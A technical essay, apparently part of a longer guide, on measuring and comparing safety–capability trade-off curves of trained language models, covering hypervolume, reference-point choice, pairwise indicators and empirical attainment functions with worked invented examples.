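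As recently as 2020, *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* called hypervolume the only Pareto-compliant indicator known, in the strict sense. That was a strong argument for using it. It has since lost much of its force, because Schäpermeier and Kerschke showed that the exact R2 integral is strictly compliant too, and Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*, added another indicator with the same property. For two objectives, measured from (0, 0), magnitude is

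1 + (highest safety + highest capability) / 2 + hypervolume / 4

A has a magnitude of 2.015 and B has a magnitude of 1.954. Adding a model that refuses every request, at (1, 0), raises B's magnitude to 2.029, which is higher than A's. Anyone can make such a model without training, and it has no use. The enlarged curve is still formally better than B, because no model in B is as safe. The hypervolume doesn't change, because the new model adds a rectangle of zero height.

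Emmerich presents the extra weight on boundary points as a systematic difference from hypervolume. This weight may be desirable in some engineering problems, but in a safety comparison it would raise a method's score for including a useless model. Strict compliance rules out indicators that contradict dominance, but it doesn't determine how to rank incomparable curves.

### What one number per curve cannot show

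A's hypervolume is 0.66 and B's is 0.6175, and the two curves are incomparable. A copy of A whose safest model is at (0.815, 0.50) instead of (0.90, 0.50) also has a hypervolume of 0.6175. A is better than this copy, because A's safest model is safer and equally capable, and the other models are the same. We therefore cannot tell from the two hypervolumes alone whether A is better than the other curve or incomparable to it.

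Using more indicators would not solve the problem in general. Zitzler and colleagues proved in 2003 that, with two or more objectives, no finite set of single-curve indicators is enough to determine in every case whether one curve is better than another, no matter how someone combines the numbers. This limit also applies to the common practice of pairing one indicator for closeness to a target with another for spread.

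The proof is a counting argument. On a straight line that slopes downward across the plot of safety and capability, no point dominates any other, so every subset of the line's points is a possible trade-off curve. The line has as many points as there are real numbers, and by Cantor's theorem any set has more subsets than elements. The k indicators assign each curve a list of k real numbers, and there are only as many such lists as there are real numbers. There are therefore more curves than lists, so at least two different curves, P and Q, must have the same value on all k indicators.

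One of them, say P, contains a point z that Q lacks. Compare each with a curve that consists of z alone. If P has other points as well, P is better than this curve. Q is not, because no point of Q is at least as good as z on both axes. But a test based only on the k numbers must give the same verdict on P and Q, so it is wrong about one of them. (The case where P has no other points needs a slightly different comparison.)

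The argument requires curves with infinitely many points, which no sweep has. If the number of models is limited, one number can store a whole curve. For example, with scores rounded to two decimals, 0.608075709050 contains all six scores of A. A computer could decode two such numbers and check whether one curve dominates the other. Zitzler and colleagues prove a general version of this and note that it has little practical use, since the size of the number doesn't indicate how good the curve is. They also show that for "at least as good on every indicator" to mean weak dominance, there must be at least as many indicators as objectives, even when each curve has only one model.

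If A has a higher hypervolume than B, measured from the same reference point, we can still conclude that A is either better than B or incomparable with it. If B weakly dominated A, the region under B would contain the whole region under A, so B's hypervolume could not be lower. Other weakly compliant indicators support the same conclusion, but IGD does not. When a paper reports only a higher hypervolume, readers can conclude that its method's curve is not worse on the measured scores, but not that it is better.

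### Comparing curves in pairs

The theorem doesn't apply to indicators that take two curves at once, because they don't reduce each curve to a number before comparing them. Checking whether A weakly dominates B only requires comparing the two curves' capabilities at the safety levels of B's models. That takes three comparisons, but the levels to check depend on B.

Epsilon is one such indicator. Another is a curve's coverage, the share of the other curve's models that it weakly dominates. A third is exclusive area, the area under one curve but not the other. The table compares A with B, and A with a copy of itself that lacks the model at (0.90, 0.50).

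| Indicator | A against B | B against A | A against shortened A | Shortened A against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive epsilon | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Coverage | 0% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Exclusive area | 0.0575 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0 |

X is better than Y exactly when ε(X, Y) is zero or negative and ε(Y, X) is positive. The equivalent condition for coverage is that X covers 100% of Y and Y covers less than 100% of X. For exclusive area, it is that X has a positive area and Y has none. All three indicators correctly show that A and B are incomparable and that A is better than its shortened copy. Epsilon and exclusive area can also show the size of an advantage, which coverage cannot.

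Researchers have to report the exclusive areas in both directions, because subtracting one from the other gives only the difference in hypervolume, here 0.0425, which doesn't show whether the curves are comparable. Zitzler and colleagues prove a similar limit for any pairwise indicator whose value in one direction determines its value in the other.

The number of results also grows quickly with the number of methods. Comparing five methods, as *BSO* did, takes 20 pairwise values instead of five single ones. These are still practical to compute, because the Python and R package moocore (2025) calculates hypervolume, epsilon and IGD+, and curves of three to ten models are small enough to check by hand. Zitzler's team recommends the pairwise epsilon indicator for general statements about which curve is better, partly because it takes little computation and is easy to interpret.

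### Whose preferences count

When two curves are incomparable, any ranking of them depends on what someone wants from a model. Tu and colleagues rewrite hypervolume, R2, IGD and IGD+ as the average satisfaction of users who each choose their favourite point from the curve. The indicators differ only in who the users are and how they judge a model, so the choice of indicator determines whose preferences the ranking reflects.

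| Indicator | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at safety 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| Capability at safety 0.90 | 0.50 | no model | A |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.66 | 0.6175 | A |
| Expected best weighted sum, all weights | 0.777 | 0.758 | A |
| Expected best weighted sum, weights 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.726 | 0.730 | B |
| Additive epsilon, shift needed to match the other curve | 0.05 | 0.05 | tie |
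| IGD+ with a pooled target | 0.025 | 0.025 | tie |

Capability at a required safety level is the best choice when a real requirement exists, such as a company's release standard. It measures what the developer needs to know, in units that everyone understands, as long as researchers fix the level in advance. If each method is tested at only a few settings, the result may depend on which method happened to produce a model just above the required level.

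Expected utility suits a method that will serve many users with different priorities, if there is some evidence of those priorities. A survey of customers might justify weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Without such evidence, spreading the weights evenly from 0 to 1 is no more neutral than any other choice, because it includes as many users who care almost only about capability as users who care almost equally about both. Weighted sums are the wrong model for users who treat safety as a limit rather than something to trade for capability.

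Hypervolume is a reasonable default for comparing methods in general when users' preferences are unknown. It reflects the whole curve and agrees with dominance, and its wide use makes results easier to compare across papers that share a reference point and benchmarks. It still assumes preferences for its imaginary users, and with the reference point at (0, 0), most of them have a minimum safety requirement below 0.60. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes hypervolume as unsuitable when users are known to judge by weighted sums, since their expected utility can then be calculated directly.

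Epsilon suits someone who must choose one method before knowing the users and wants to limit the worst possible loss. It is also the best of these indicators for checking a claim that one curve is better, because if epsilon is zero or negative in one direction and positive in the other, the claim needs no assumption about preferences. It is less informative in a close comparison, since a single pair of models determines the result.

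IGD+ makes sense when the target is a curve that someone wants to reproduce. Rewarded soups, for example, averages trained models to avoid most of the training runs in a sweep. A team could train the full sweep once, use it as the target, and measure how far the averaged models' curve falls short. There is no such target for ranking two new safety methods, and a target pooled from the compared methods' results makes each method's score depend on which other methods the researchers included.

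## Choosing the reference point and the scale for hypervolume

Hypervolume depends on the reference point, the bad corner from which the area is measured. Measured from (0, 0), curve A has a hypervolume of 0.66 and curve B has 0.6175. When the same curves are measured from (0.60, 0.50), B has the larger hypervolume, 0.0425 compared with 0.03 for A. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2015), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, call the reference point "arbitrary" and say the freedom to choose it is often unwanted.

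### Why the reference point can change the winner

Suppose the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (r1, r2), where r1 is a safety score and r2 a capability score, and no model on either curve scores below r1 or r2. The move cuts two strips off the area under each curve. One is r1 wide and as high as the curve's best capability. The other is r2 high and as long as the curve's best safety. The strips overlap in a rectangle of area r1 × r2, which has to be added back once because subtracting both strips removes it twice:

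A: 0.66 − 0.80 r1 − 0.90 r2 + r1 r2

B: 0.6175 − 0.75 r1 − 0.85 r2 + r1 r2

A minus B: 0.0425 − 0.05 (r1 + r2)

A therefore wins only when r1 + r2 is below 0.85.

The 0.05 in the last line is the gap between the two curves' best capabilities (0.80 and 0.75), and also between their best safety scores (0.90 and 0.85). The middle models don't affect it. With two objectives, as long as the reference point stays below every model, moving it changes only how much the models at the ends of a curve contribute. A has the more extreme ends, so a distant reference point favours A, and a close one favours B, which is stronger in the middle. At (0.60, 0.50), all of A's area comes from its middle model, because one of its end models is no safer than the reference point and the other is no more capable.

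Adding the starting model to both curves makes the comparison less dependent on the reference point. If that model scores (0.40, 0.85), both curves have the same best capability, and the terms with r1 cancel. A's lead becomes 0.0225 − 0.05 r2 for any r1 up to 0.40, so it depends only on the reference point's capability coordinate, r2.

### Reference points taken from the results

Researchers usually place the reference point at or slightly beyond the worst score on each objective. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, collect the non-dominated models of every method from every run, find the lowest and highest score on each objective, and calculate

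r = lowest − 0.1 × (highest − lowest)

This lets every model count toward the hypervolume while keeping the reference point fairly close to the curves. *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) uses the worst values with no margin and notes that the choice directly affects how the methods compare.

With A and B alone, safety runs from 0.60 to 0.90 and capability from 0.50 to 0.80, so the 10% rule gives (0.57, 0.47) and B wins. But adding a third method to the comparison can reverse the result:

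| Methods compared | Reference point | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.57, 0.47) | 0.049 | 0.058 | B |
| A, B and a weak baseline at (0.20, 0.60) | (0.13, 0.47) | 0.194 | 0.182 | A |
| A, B and a starting model at (0.10, 0.85) | (0.02, 0.465) | 0.235 | 0.217 | A |

Four of the six models on A and B dominate the weak baseline, so nobody would choose to use it. Including it still changes which curve wins, because its low safety score moves the reference point. A team could cause this reversal unintentionally by adding an old method for completeness.

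Some versions of the rule first pool the models from all methods and remove the dominated ones. The weak baseline would then not affect the reference point, but the starting model still would, because no other model is as capable and so none dominates it. Extra replicates can also move the reference point, because the lowest score can only stay the same or fall as runs are added.

A rule based on the results can also fail when some methods are much worse than others. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, compared four algorithms on problems with up to 5,000 variables. On the larger problems, a reference point based on the best pooled solutions could leave every algorithm except the best with a hypervolume of zero. They therefore generated solutions at random, kept the non-dominated ones, and applied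 the 10% rule to those. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) does the same. This reference point doesn't depend on which algorithms are compared, but it may lie far from the good solutions, which gives the ends of each curve more weight.

### A rule based on the number of models

Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018), in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, found no agreed margin between the reference point and the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective on the true front. On one standard test problem, earlier papers had placed the reference point at the nadir point or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it.

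Their own rule sets the margin by the number of models. It assumes that lower scores are better and rescales each objective so that the front runs from 0 at best to 1 at worst. Suppose the front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with μ evenly spaced points including both ends. Neighbouring points are then 1/(μ − 1) apart on each axis. Each point between the ends adds a square with sides of 1/(μ − 1) that no other point covers. With the reference point at (r, r), each end point adds a rectangle with one side of 1/(μ − 1) and the other of r − 1. The end points therefore add as much as the others when

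r = 1 + 1/(μ − 1)

When r is below the value given by the formula, the end points influence the hypervolume less than the other points do, and at r = 1 they have no influence. When r is above that value, they have more influence than the others. The formula also gives the smallest r at which the optimal placement of μ points on a straight front includes both ends.

When higher scores are better, the same rule puts the reference point below the worst score by 1/(μ − 1) of the range. With three models, as on A and B, this margin is half the range, so the reference point is (0.45, 0.35). The table compares this margin with those from earlier papers. Its second column gives the weight of an end model relative to the middle one on a straight, evenly spaced curve of three models.

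| Margin, as a share of the range | Weight of an end model | Reference point for A and B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | (0.60, 0.50) | B by 0.0125 |
| 1% | 0.02 | (0.597, 0.497) | B by 0.0122 |
| 10% | 0.2 | (0.57, 0.47) | B by 0.0095 |
| 40% | 0.8 | (0.48, 0.38) | B by 0.0005 |
| 50% (the rule for three models) | 1 | (0.45, 0.35) | A by 0.0025 |
| 100% | 2 | (0.30, 0.20) | A by 0.0175 |

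A margin of 10% gives equal weights when a curve has 11 models. Most safety sweeps have fewer, so a 10% margin gives their end models less weight than the others. Equal weighting evens out the models' influence on the hypervolume, but it doesn't reflect what users want. A company that would never release a model with a safety of 0.60 has no reason to give A's most capable model the same weight as the others.

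The rule also assumes that the compared sets are the same size and that the true front is known. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) adapts it to real results from five methods for training classifiers that are both accurate and fair between groups. The paper sets the limits of each axis to the most extreme scores of any method or seed, and μ to the largest number of models on any one curve. Both choices make the comparison between two methods depend on the other methods included. If a third method had four models on its curve, all within the range of A and B, the margin would fall from a half to a third of the range. The reference point would move to (0.50, 0.40), and B would win by 0.0025.

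Sakata and Fukuchi checked this sensitivity by trying 30 margins, from about 1% to 50% of the range, and found that the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. This is good evidence that the margin did not determine their result. In the same check, the ranking of A and B would reverse at a margin of about 42%.

### Curved fronts and more than two objectives

The 1 + 1/(μ − 1) rule gives models equal weight only on a straight front. Curve A bulges outwards, towards high safety and high capability. With the reference point at (0.45, 0.35), its most capable model adds 0.015 of hypervolume that no other model covers, its middle model adds 0.030 and its safest model adds 0.0225. The middle model therefore has twice the weight of the most capable one.

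On a front that bulges outwards, the end points can add so little hypervolume that the best set leaves them out. In a 2022 article, Ishibuchi and colleagues searched for the nine points with the largest hypervolume on such a front. The set they found included neither end point, even though the reference point was at r = 2, well beyond the 1.125 that the rule gives for nine points.

A front that bends inwards has the opposite problem. Friedrich and colleagues analyse fronts where one score equals a constant c divided by the other, with both scores running from 1 to c and higher scores better. They prove that the best set of μ points includes both ends if neither coordinate of the reference point exceeds

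c^(−1/(μ − 1))

For c = 4 and three points, this limit is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the worst score, or 17% of the range. A straight front requires a margin of 50%. The right margin therefore depends on the shape of the front as well as the number of points, and researchers rarely know the shape before they train the models.

With more than two objectives, the reference point can affect many more points than the ends. A safety comparison has three objectives if it also includes a score such as mathematics. Ishibuchi's 2022 article compares four sets of 66 points on a flat, triangular front with three objectives, using reference points from r = 1 to r = 10:

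| Reference point | Set with the largest hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.05 | only points away from the edges |
| 1.06 to 1.29 | points spread evenly over the whole front |
| 1.30 to 6.08 | mostly points on the edges |
| 6.09 to 10 | only points on the edges |

If the triangle is flipped, the evenly spread set has the highest hypervolume at all of these reference points. Many popular test problems have triangles of this second kind, which has helped to hide how much the reference point matters.

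The 2018 paper extends the rule to more objectives by replacing μ − 1 with H, the number of intervals along each side of the triangle. An even grid of 66 points has H = 10, so the rule gives r = 1.1, which is within the range where the evenly spread set scores highest. For six models with three scores each, H = 2, so r = 1.5 and the reference point is half a range beyond the worst scores. A wrong choice matters more as the number of objectives grows. For 1,001 points on a flat front with five objectives, r = 1.1 gives every point the same weight, while r = 1.5 gives the most extreme points 625 times the weight of interior points.

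The extended rule also fails on some curved fronts. The 2018 paper compared seven sets of 91 points on a three-objective front that bulges outwards. Near the recommended value of r = 1.083, a set concentrated around the centre scored highest. The evenly spread set scored highest only when r was 1.6 or more.

### Which rescalings preserve the ranking

Changing the units of an axis doesn't affect the ranking if the reference point is converted in the same way. Suppose safety becomes a × safety + b and capability becomes c × capability + d, where a and c are positive. Every rectangle then becomes a times as wide and c times as high, so every hypervolume is multiplied by a × c. For example, converting both scores from fractions to percentages multiplies every hypervolume by 10,000.

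Stretching the safety axis doesn't give safety more weight in the comparison, because stretching it by a factor of two doubles both A's and B's hypervolume. Someone who cares more about one part of the curve has to move the reference point, use a nonlinear scale or choose another indicator.

Rescaling scores to limits taken from the data can change the ranking, even though the calculation is linear, because it can unintentionally move the reference point. Suppose a researcher rescales the pooled scores of A and B so that the worst on each axis becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, and then measures hypervolume from (0, 0). That point is (0.60, 0.50) in the original units, and B has the larger hypervolume, 0.47 to 0.33. When hypervolume is measured from (0, 0) on the original scores, A has the larger one.

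Rescaling each method by its own limits is worse, because it removes real differences between methods. A, B, and a copy of A with every score lowered by 0.05 would all score 1/3, although A strictly dominates the copy. Rescaling each replicate by its own limits is the same error. It puts the replicates' hypervolumes in different units, so their average has no clear meaning.

Logarithms preserve dominance, because a higher score stays higher, but they don't preserve the ranking by hypervolume. They can seem natural for safety, since a fall in unsafe answers from 2% to 1% may matter as much as a fall from 20% to 10%. Suppose the safety axis shows the base-10 logarithm of 1/(1 − safety), and the reference point has a safety of 0.60 and a capability of 0.35 on either scale:

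| Safety scale | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.075 | 0.080 | B |
| Logarithmic | 0.131 | 0.128 | A |

The logarithm stretches the safe end of the axis, where A has the safest model. Either scale is valid, and the choice depends on how much you think a small failure rate matters. But on the logarithmic scale, a model with no unsafe answers in the test would have an infinite safety score, even if the test had only 20 prompts.

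Fixed limits avoid the problems of limits taken from the data. *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation* (2025) publishes a reference point and an ideal point for each problem and uses them for every method. For planning routes through 20 cities with two kinds of cost, the reference point is (20, 20) and the ideal point is (0, 0). The paper divides each hypervolume by the area between the two points to give a share of the best conceivable result. For A and B, with a reference point of (0.60, 0.50) and an ideal point of (1, 1), the shares are 15% and 21%. Dividing both hypervolumes by the same area cannot change their order, and other researchers can add methods later without recalculating the old results.

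### Choosing a reference point with a meaning

The hypervolume from (r1, r2) adds up the capability above r2 that a method offers at every required safety level from r1 to 1. The best r1 is therefore the lowest safety that anyone would accept, and the best r2 is the lowest capability that would still be useful. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, r2 should be at least 0.25, because guessing achieves that. Researchers should fix both numbers before they see the results and give the reason for each.

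The starting model's safety score can serve as the reference point's safety coordinate if nobody would want safety training that makes a model less safe. Its capability score is usually a bad choice for the capability coordinate. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator for several goals at once, uses the starting model's scores as the reference point for its main results, which makes sense when training should improve every score. But safety training usually lowers capability, and with this reference point, a safer model that had lost any capability would add nothing to the hypervolume.

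Models at or below the reference point on either axis add no area, so a reference point set at a strict safety requirement ignores models that only just meet it. If the requirement is 0.80, B's model at (0.80, 0.65) is the most capable model that passes. But with a reference point of (0.80, 0.25), that model adds nothing, and A scores higher, 0.025 to 0.015, because its safest model exceeds the requirement by more. For a single fixed requirement, comparing capability directly at that safety level is better. Hypervolume suits a developer who expects the requirement to rise but doesn't know by how much.

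Even a well-justified reference point is one of several reasonable choices. In the 2022 article, Ishibuchi and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with more than one point, such as r = 1.2 and r = 2, and adding another indicator if the results disagree. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports hypervolume from two reference points on a five-objective task. Its method had eight times the hypervolume of the nearest competitor from the closer point and about four times from the more distant one, so the choice changed the size of the lead but not the winner. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026), which calls the reference point "a modeling input", solves the same problems once with a close point and once with a distant one, then measures both sets of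 results from each point.

You can compute the result for a grid of reference points without further training or testing. The table shows A's hypervolume minus B's, so a negative number means B's is larger.

| Safety of the reference point | Capability 0 | Capability 0.20 | Capability 0.40 | Capability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0425 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.0175 |
| 0.40 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |
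| 0.60 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | −0.0075 | −0.0125 |
| 0.70 | 0.0175 | 0.0075 | −0.0025 | −0.0075 |
| 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |

In a paper, this could be a small plot with the reference point's safety on one axis, its capability on the other, and colour showing the size and direction of the lead. A mark would show the reference point the researchers chose in advance, and readers with other standards could find their own reference points. Readers who accept a capability of 0.20 would prefer A at every safety level in the table, while most who require 0.50 would prefer B.

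If the plot covers every possible reference point, it also shows whether one curve weakly dominates the other. Suppose B has a model that no model on A matches on both axes. A reference point just below that model on both axes, such as (0.84, 0.54) for B's model at (0.85, 0.55), gives B a small positive area and A none. A curve that never trails from any reference point must therefore match every model on the other curve, which means it weakly dominates that curve. Conversely, a curve that weakly dominates another covers at least as much area from any reference point. When one curve is better than another, the choice of reference point can change the size of its lead, or reduce it to zero by excluding the models that differ, but cannot put the other curve ahead.

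## Empirical attainment functions: how curves vary between replicates

Every comparison of methods A and B so far has used one sweep of each, and some of the leads might shrink or reverse if researchers reran both sweeps with new seeds. The attainment function gives how often a method would meet a given pair of targets over many such replicates.

### From attainment surfaces to a probability

The idea began as a way to plot repeated runs. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, pointed out that plotting the solutions of many runs together shows how good individual solutions tend to be, but largely hides how each run's solutions were spread along the trade-off. They instead drew each run as a staircase, called an attainment surface, which separates the targets the run met from those it missed.

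Plotting the staircases from several runs together divides the targets into those that every run met, those that no run met, and a band between them that only some runs met. Each target in the band can be labelled with the percentage of runs that met it, and the 50% line shows typical performance. Fonseca and Fleming used this method on 21 runs each of two genetic algorithms for designing a controller. The algorithm that forced its solutions to spread out did better at the ends of the curve and, less clearly, worse in the middle.

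Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001), in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function*, turned the percentages into a formal definition. For a safety target s and a capability target c, with higher scores better, it reads:

α(s, c) = probability that a replicate contains a model with safety of at least s and capability of at least c

The empirical attainment function (EAF) estimates this from n replicates:

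αₙ(s, c) = (number of replicates that contain such a model) / n

The same model has to meet both targets, and a replicate counts once no matter how many of its models do. If each replicate contained only one model, α would be an ordinary cumulative distribution function, apart from the direction of the inequalities.

The attainment function uses only the order of the scores. It therefore needs no reference point, and putting safety on a logarithmic scale doesn't change which replicates meet a target.

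### Five replicates of each method

Suppose researchers train both sweeps five times. In these invented results, the first replicate of each method is the curve from the earlier examples.

| Replicate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80), (0.75, 0.70), (0.90, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.75), (0.80, 0.65), (0.85, 0.55) |
| 2 | (0.65, 0.80), (0.75, 0.65), (0.85, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.75), (0.75, 0.70), (0.85, 0.60) |
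| 3 | (0.60, 0.85), (0.80, 0.70), (0.90, 0.45) | (0.65, 0.75), (0.80, 0.60), (0.90, 0.50) |
| 4 | (0.55, 0.80), (0.70, 0.65), (0.85, 0.45) | (0.70, 0.70), (0.80, 0.65), (0.85, 0.55) |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.75), (0.75, 0.70), (0.95, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.75), (0.80, 0.70), (0.85, 0.50) |

Calculating the EAF at a target only requires counting the replicates that reach it. Replicates 1, 2 and 3 of method A each have a model with safety of at least 0.60 and capability of at least 0.80. In replicate 4 the most capable model is not safe enough, and in replicate 5 it is not capable enough, so A's attainment at this target is 60%.

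| Target (safety, capability) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | 60% | 0% |
| (0.70, 0.70) | 60% | 80% |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 20% | 100% |
| (0.85, 0.50) | 60% | 100% |
| (0.90, 0.45) | 60% | 20% |

At each required safety level, each of the five replicates has a best capability. The third highest of these values gives the median attainment surface, because three of the five replicates reach it. The lowest gives the worst surface, which every replicate reaches, and the highest gives the best surface, which at least one reaches.

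| Required safety | A: worst | A: median | A: best | B: worst | B: median | B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
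| 0.90 | no model | 0.45 | 0.50 | no model | no model | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | no model | no model | 0.50 | no model | no model | no model |

B's median surface is the same as its first replicate's curve. A's is slightly below its first replicate's curve at the safe end, because only two of A's five replicates have a model as good as (0.90, 0.50).

A corner of an attainment surface may not match any trained model. A's worst surface has a corner at (0.55, 0.75), which combines the safety of a model in replicate 4 with the capability of one in replicate 5. Fonseca, Guerreiro and colleagues (2011) prove in *On the Computation of the Empirical Attainment Function* that every corner combines the lowest scores among models from different replicates, or comes from a single model on the best surface. With two objectives, a surface has at most as many corners as there are models in all the replicates together,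 which is 15 here.

The attainment percentages apply to each target separately, so half the replicates need not reach the whole median surface. Only replicate 1 of each method matches that method's median surface at every safety level. Fonseca and Fleming considered this separate treatment of targets perhaps the main limitation of their results.

### Where the two methods differ

López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete (2010), in *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms*, compare two methods by subtracting one empirical attainment function from the other at every target where either changes, and shading the plot by the size of the difference. In their example, with 25 runs of each algorithm, one algorithm was better at both ends of the curve and the other was very slightly better in the centre. Most of the individual curves were incomparable, so checking only for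 dominance would have revealed little.

The table is a coarse version of such a map for A and B. It gives A's attainment minus B's, in percentage points.

| Safety target | Capability 0.50 | Capability 0.60 | Capability 0.70 | Capability 0.75 | Capability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 | +60 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −60 | +20 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −20 | −20 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
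| 0.80 | −20 | −80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −40 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's clearest advantage is at a safety of 0.80 and a capability of 0.60, a target that all five B replicates meet but only one A replicate does. A difference of zero can mean that both methods always meet the target, as in the top left, or that neither ever does, as in the bottom right.

With five replicates, a single replicate changes the attainment rate by 20 percentage points, so most of the differences on this map could be due to chance. Even five successes out of five are weak evidence, because a method that meets a target in only 55% of replicates has a 5% chance of meeting it in all five. A permutation test can check whether the largest difference on the map is bigger than chance would explain.

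The map also shows where a difference in average hypervolume comes from. *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011) shows that a method's average hypervolume is the integral of its attainment function over all targets above the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), the average is 0.650 for A and 0.614 for B. A gains 0.0345 over B at safety requirements up to 0.60 and 0.0145 at those above 0.85, but loses 0.013 in between.

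### Pooling all seeds into one curve

Some researchers might pool the models from all seeds, remove the dominated ones and plot the rest as the method's curve. This gives the best surface rather than a typical one. A's pooled curve runs through (0.60, 0.85), (0.65, 0.80), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.50), which come from three different replicates. Its hypervolume is 0.73, compared with 0.695 for A's best single replicate.

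Pooling can also hide a real difference. At a required safety of 0.80, the pooled curves for A and B tie at a capability of 0.70, but A's 0.70 came from one lucky run. The median capability across replicates is 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B.

A pooled curve can only improve as researchers add replicates, so a team with ten has an advantage over a team with five. It is the right curve for a developer who will train all fifteen models and release the best, but the method then requires fifteen runs rather than three. The worst surface can only get worse with more replicates. Bands from the lowest to the highest score, like those in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also widen as researchers add runs. The 25% and 75% surfaces are a more stable measure of the variation.

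Showing a single replicate avoids the bias of pooling but leaves out the variation between replicates. López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete note that the "representative" run in such plots is often chosen arbitrarily. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model for safety against an attacking model that learns alongside it, reports a single representative run in its main tables. Its appendix gives every result from three seeds of DACE and three of a competing method. The differences between the two methods in the core safety scores were ten to a hundred times larger than the variation between seeds, but the paper treats the differences in instruction following and in answering harmless requests as noise. Publishing the scores of every seed lets readers set their own targets and count how many runs meet them.

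### Averaging the scores at each setting

Another common summary averages the safety and capability scores at each setting across seeds and draws a curve through the averages. Points on this curve may not match any model the method produces. Suppose one setting gives (0.95, 0.30) with half the seeds and (0.55, 0.80) with the other half. The average is (0.75, 0.55), but no model reaches both of those scores. Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall warn that an average of non-dominated points can even lie beyond the best achievable curve if that curve bends inwards.

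Averages also hide whether failures occur together. Take two more invented methods, C and D, with three settings and five replicates each. A successful run gives the scores of curve A at its setting, and a failed run gives (0.30, 0.30). All three of C's failures occur in the same replicate, while D's occur in three different replicates, one at each setting. Both methods then have the same averages: (0.54, 0.70), (0.66, 0.62) and (0.78, 0.46). Their attainment is different:

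| Target | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80), which only the weakest setting can meet | 80% | 80% |
| (0.90, 0.50), which only the strongest setting can meet | 80% | 80% |
| (0.60, 0.70), which the weakest and middle settings can meet | 80% | 100% |
| (0.60, 0.80) and (0.90, 0.50) in the same replicate | 80% | 60% |

D is more reliable for a developer who needs one model at (0.60, 0.70), because if the run at one setting fails, a run at another setting can make up for it. C is more reliable for a developer who needs two models from the same sweep, such as a cautious one for the public and a more capable one for vetted researchers.

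### Two targets in the same replicate

The last row of the table is a value of the second-order attainment function. Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, define it for two targets z₁ and z₂, each a pair of safety and capability scores:

α₂(z₁, z₂) = probability that the same replicate meets both z₁ and z₂

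The two targets may be met by different models. Subtracting the value expected if the two events were unrelated gives a covariance:

cov(z₁, z₂) = α₂(z₁, z₂) − α(z₁) × α(z₂)

The covariance ranges from −0.25 to 0.25. For the two targets in the last row, it is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for C and 0.60 − 0.64 = −0.04 for D. C's value is positive because each of its runs reaches either both targets or neither.

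Fonseca and colleagues applied this to the two genetic algorithms from the 1996 paper. For the algorithm that spreads out its solutions, some pairs of distant targets had a covariance below −0.21, close to the minimum. The algorithm met each of those targets in about half its runs but almost never met both in the same run. The spreading was meant to cover the whole curve, yet the other algorithm had no covariance as strongly negative.

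For EvoPref, the evolutionary method for language models, Guo and colleagues report that, on average over 30 runs, 34% of the final models favoured helpfulness and 28% favoured safety. The second-order function would show how often a single run produced both a very helpful model and a very safe one, which these averages don't show.

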